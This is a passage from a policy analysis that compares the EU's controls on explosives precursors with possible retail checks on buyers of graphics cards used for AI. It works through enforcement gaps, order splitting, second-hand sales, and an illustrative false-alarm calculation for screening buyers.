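Another problem is slow national implementation. The regulation applies directly in every EU country, but each government has to appoint inspectors and set penalties. In November 2025, almost five years after the rules took effect, the Commission's overview still listed new legislation as under development in Bulgaria, Czechia, Poland and Romania. It had no further information for seven other countries, which may only mean they hadn't updated their entries. Novinata.bg's *Затягат контрола върху вещества за производство на експлозиви заради заплахата от тероризъм* reports that the Bulgarian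 government has approved a bill with penalties for companies that sell banned precursors to consumers or fail to report suspicious sales. The bill would also end the special labelling of these products, because labels might point people towards chemicals they could misuse. The Northern Ireland Office (2025), which administers the EU rules there after Brexit, was still consulting in May 2025 on the local changes needed to implement them fully.

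Cross-border sales make checks harder. A product can be legal with a licence in Sweden but banned for the same private buyer in Belgium, and countries can choose whether to recognise each other's licences. Sellers keep their own records and report to the country where the sale took place, and Germany alone has 16 regional contact points. The regulation doesn't create a shared register of purchases, so an investigator who wants to trace everything one buyer has bought has to ask many sellers.

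Online sales are probably the hardest to supervise, since the seller never meets the buyer and the marketplace only has to help. EU lawmakers want stricter duties for marketplaces in a parallel law on chemicals used to make illegal drugs. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* reports that two European Parliament committees backed a draft by 85 votes to four. The draft would require marketplaces to check sellers but not buyers. They would have to verify that a seller is authorised before its listing goes live, and suspend sellers or remove listings that break the rules.

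The revision may also extend the precursor rules to more chemicals. On its 2025 consultation page, *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the European Commission asked about the threat from "alternative explosives precursors" and how to control them. This suggests it is worried about people switching to unlisted chemicals.

### How graphics cards differ

The regulation mostly works by keeping the public from buying strong chemicals, and screening applies to the smaller number of business customers who remain. Ordinary people lose little, since a weaker product will usually do the same job at home. The equivalent for graphics cards would be a performance limit above which only businesses and licence holders could buy. But consumers are the main market for gaming cards, including the fastest ones. Private owners probably have 1 to 4 million cards with 24 GB of memory or more, and a gamer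 who wants an RTX 5090 would not consider a slower card an adequate substitute.

Almost all buyers of explosives ingredients and graphics cards have legitimate reasons, but asking for those reasons is more useful to a chemical seller. A buyer who can't explain why they need a drum of acid gives the seller a reason for suspicion. A graphics-card buyer can say "games", and the answer will nearly always be true. Someone who gives that answer falsely can make the same purchase as a gamer, because one card is enough for fine-tuning. Whatever makes the use dangerous, such as the choice of training data, happens later, where the shop can't see it.

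Unlike chemicals, which are used up, graphics cards last for years and change hands. The EU gave private owners of newly restricted chemicals until February 2022 to use up or get rid of what they had bought legally. A similar deadline for graphics cards would leave millions of people with expensive hardware they had to license or surrender. If sales records were kept for 18 months, the record of an RTX 4090 sold at its launch in October 2022 would have expired in April 2024, but the card is still useful for AI today. Many of the cards that once mined Ethereum have had at least two owners. Chemical companies might keep a promise to resell only to buyers who make the same promise, but few people who sell an old card on eBay would enforce it.

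Concentration is a convenient threshold because buying in smaller amounts doesn't change it. A limit on the TPP or memory of a single card would have the same advantage, because splitting an order doesn't change either figure. But for larger training runs the number of cards matters, and a buyer can easily split them across several orders. Someone who bought one RTX 4090 from each of three shops would exceed the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring purchases unnoticed, unless the shops shared records. The EU's licences solve this problem on a small scale by keeping a running total of each buyer's purchases across shops, but that requires every buyer to have a licence.

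### An illustrative calculation

How useful a check would be depends heavily on how rare dangerous buyers are. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that shops sell 10 million gaming cards a year, each to a different buyer, and that one buyer in 100,000 is of concern. That makes 100 people. Suppose too that a check wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buyers, which would be a good result for a shop assistant with a form. The share of flagged buyers who are really of concern is:

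share = (buyers of concern who are flagged) ÷ (all buyers who are flagged)

The check wrongly flags 1% of the 9,999,900 ordinary buyers, or about 100,000 people. If it also catches all 100 buyers of concern, about one in 1,000 flagged buyers is of concern. For half of the flagged buyers to be of concern, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.001%.

That calculation is optimistic. If dangerous buyers look like everyone else, the check is no better than picking customers at random. It finds one of the 100 and still flags 100,000 ordinary buyers.

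Now suppose shops check only orders of ten cards or more, there are 20,000 such orders a year, and 20 of the 100 buyers of concern place one. The same check would produce about 200 false alarms and find at most 20 of those buyers.

| Who is checked | Ordinary buyers flagged | Buyers of concern found | Share of flagged buyers who are of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a check that catches all buyers of concern | 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
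| Everyone, with a check that can't tell them apart | 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Orders of ten or more | 200 | up to 20 | 1 in 11 |
| Orders of ten or more, if half of the 20 split their orders | 200 | up to 10 | 1 in 21 |

At ten minutes per check, checking bulk orders would take about 3,300 hours a year, or fewer than two full-time staff for the whole industry. Checking every buyer the same way would take more than 800 full-time staff. But checking only bulk orders misses the small users, who are at least 80 of the 100 people. A spending limit on Vast.ai would miss small users too.

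### Should shops check anyway?

Supporters of retail checks can reply that the calculation counts only alarms at the time of sale. A shop could record every buyer's name and flag nobody, which would produce no false alarms. Police would consult the records only once they had a suspect, to learn whether that person had bought one card or forty. This is the strongest reason for the EU's 18-month rule, and it doesn't depend on shop staff judging customers well.

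Sales records would probably help less with graphics cards than with explosives. After a bombing, investigators can identify the chemical from its residue and look for people who bought it. A harmful AI model can't normally be traced to the card that trained it, so investigators would have to start from other evidence, such as an online account or a payment. With 10 million sales a year and records kept for 18 months, shops would hold 15 million records at any time. This raises the same privacy objection as the 2024 proposal for cloud companies, and a leak would give burglars a list of addresses with expensive computers.

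Deterrence is a better argument for checks than the calculation suggests, because some people who would misuse a card are impulsive or badly prepared and might give up if they had to show identification. But a determined buyer can easily go to a private seller, who won't ask for a passport, or start renting on Vast.ai with a $5 deposit. The EU limits private sales of chemicals by banning possession as well as sale, so even a second-hand buyer breaks the law. Without a similar ban on unregistered graphics cards, which would be very unpopular and hard to enforce, checks in shops would push the buyers who most want to avoid them into private sales.

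Cost is a fairly weak objection to identity checks. At $1 or $2 per automated check, screening all 10 million buyers would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, and each check would cost less than 0.1% of the price of an RTX 5090. The burden would be greater for small shops, which would have to buy or build a system and store the records securely. Customers without accepted documents would be unable to buy.

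When a company orders fifty cards, the seller can ask for its registration number and what the cards are for, then check that the answer fits the company's business. The EU requires this for explosives ingredients, and some brokers of used data-centre chips already do it. Checking regular customers once a year would spare them from repeating the process for every order. Shops would still need a way to notice a buyer who avoids the check by buying nine cards at a time. A large retailer could do this with its own customer accounts, but competing shops would have to share theirs.
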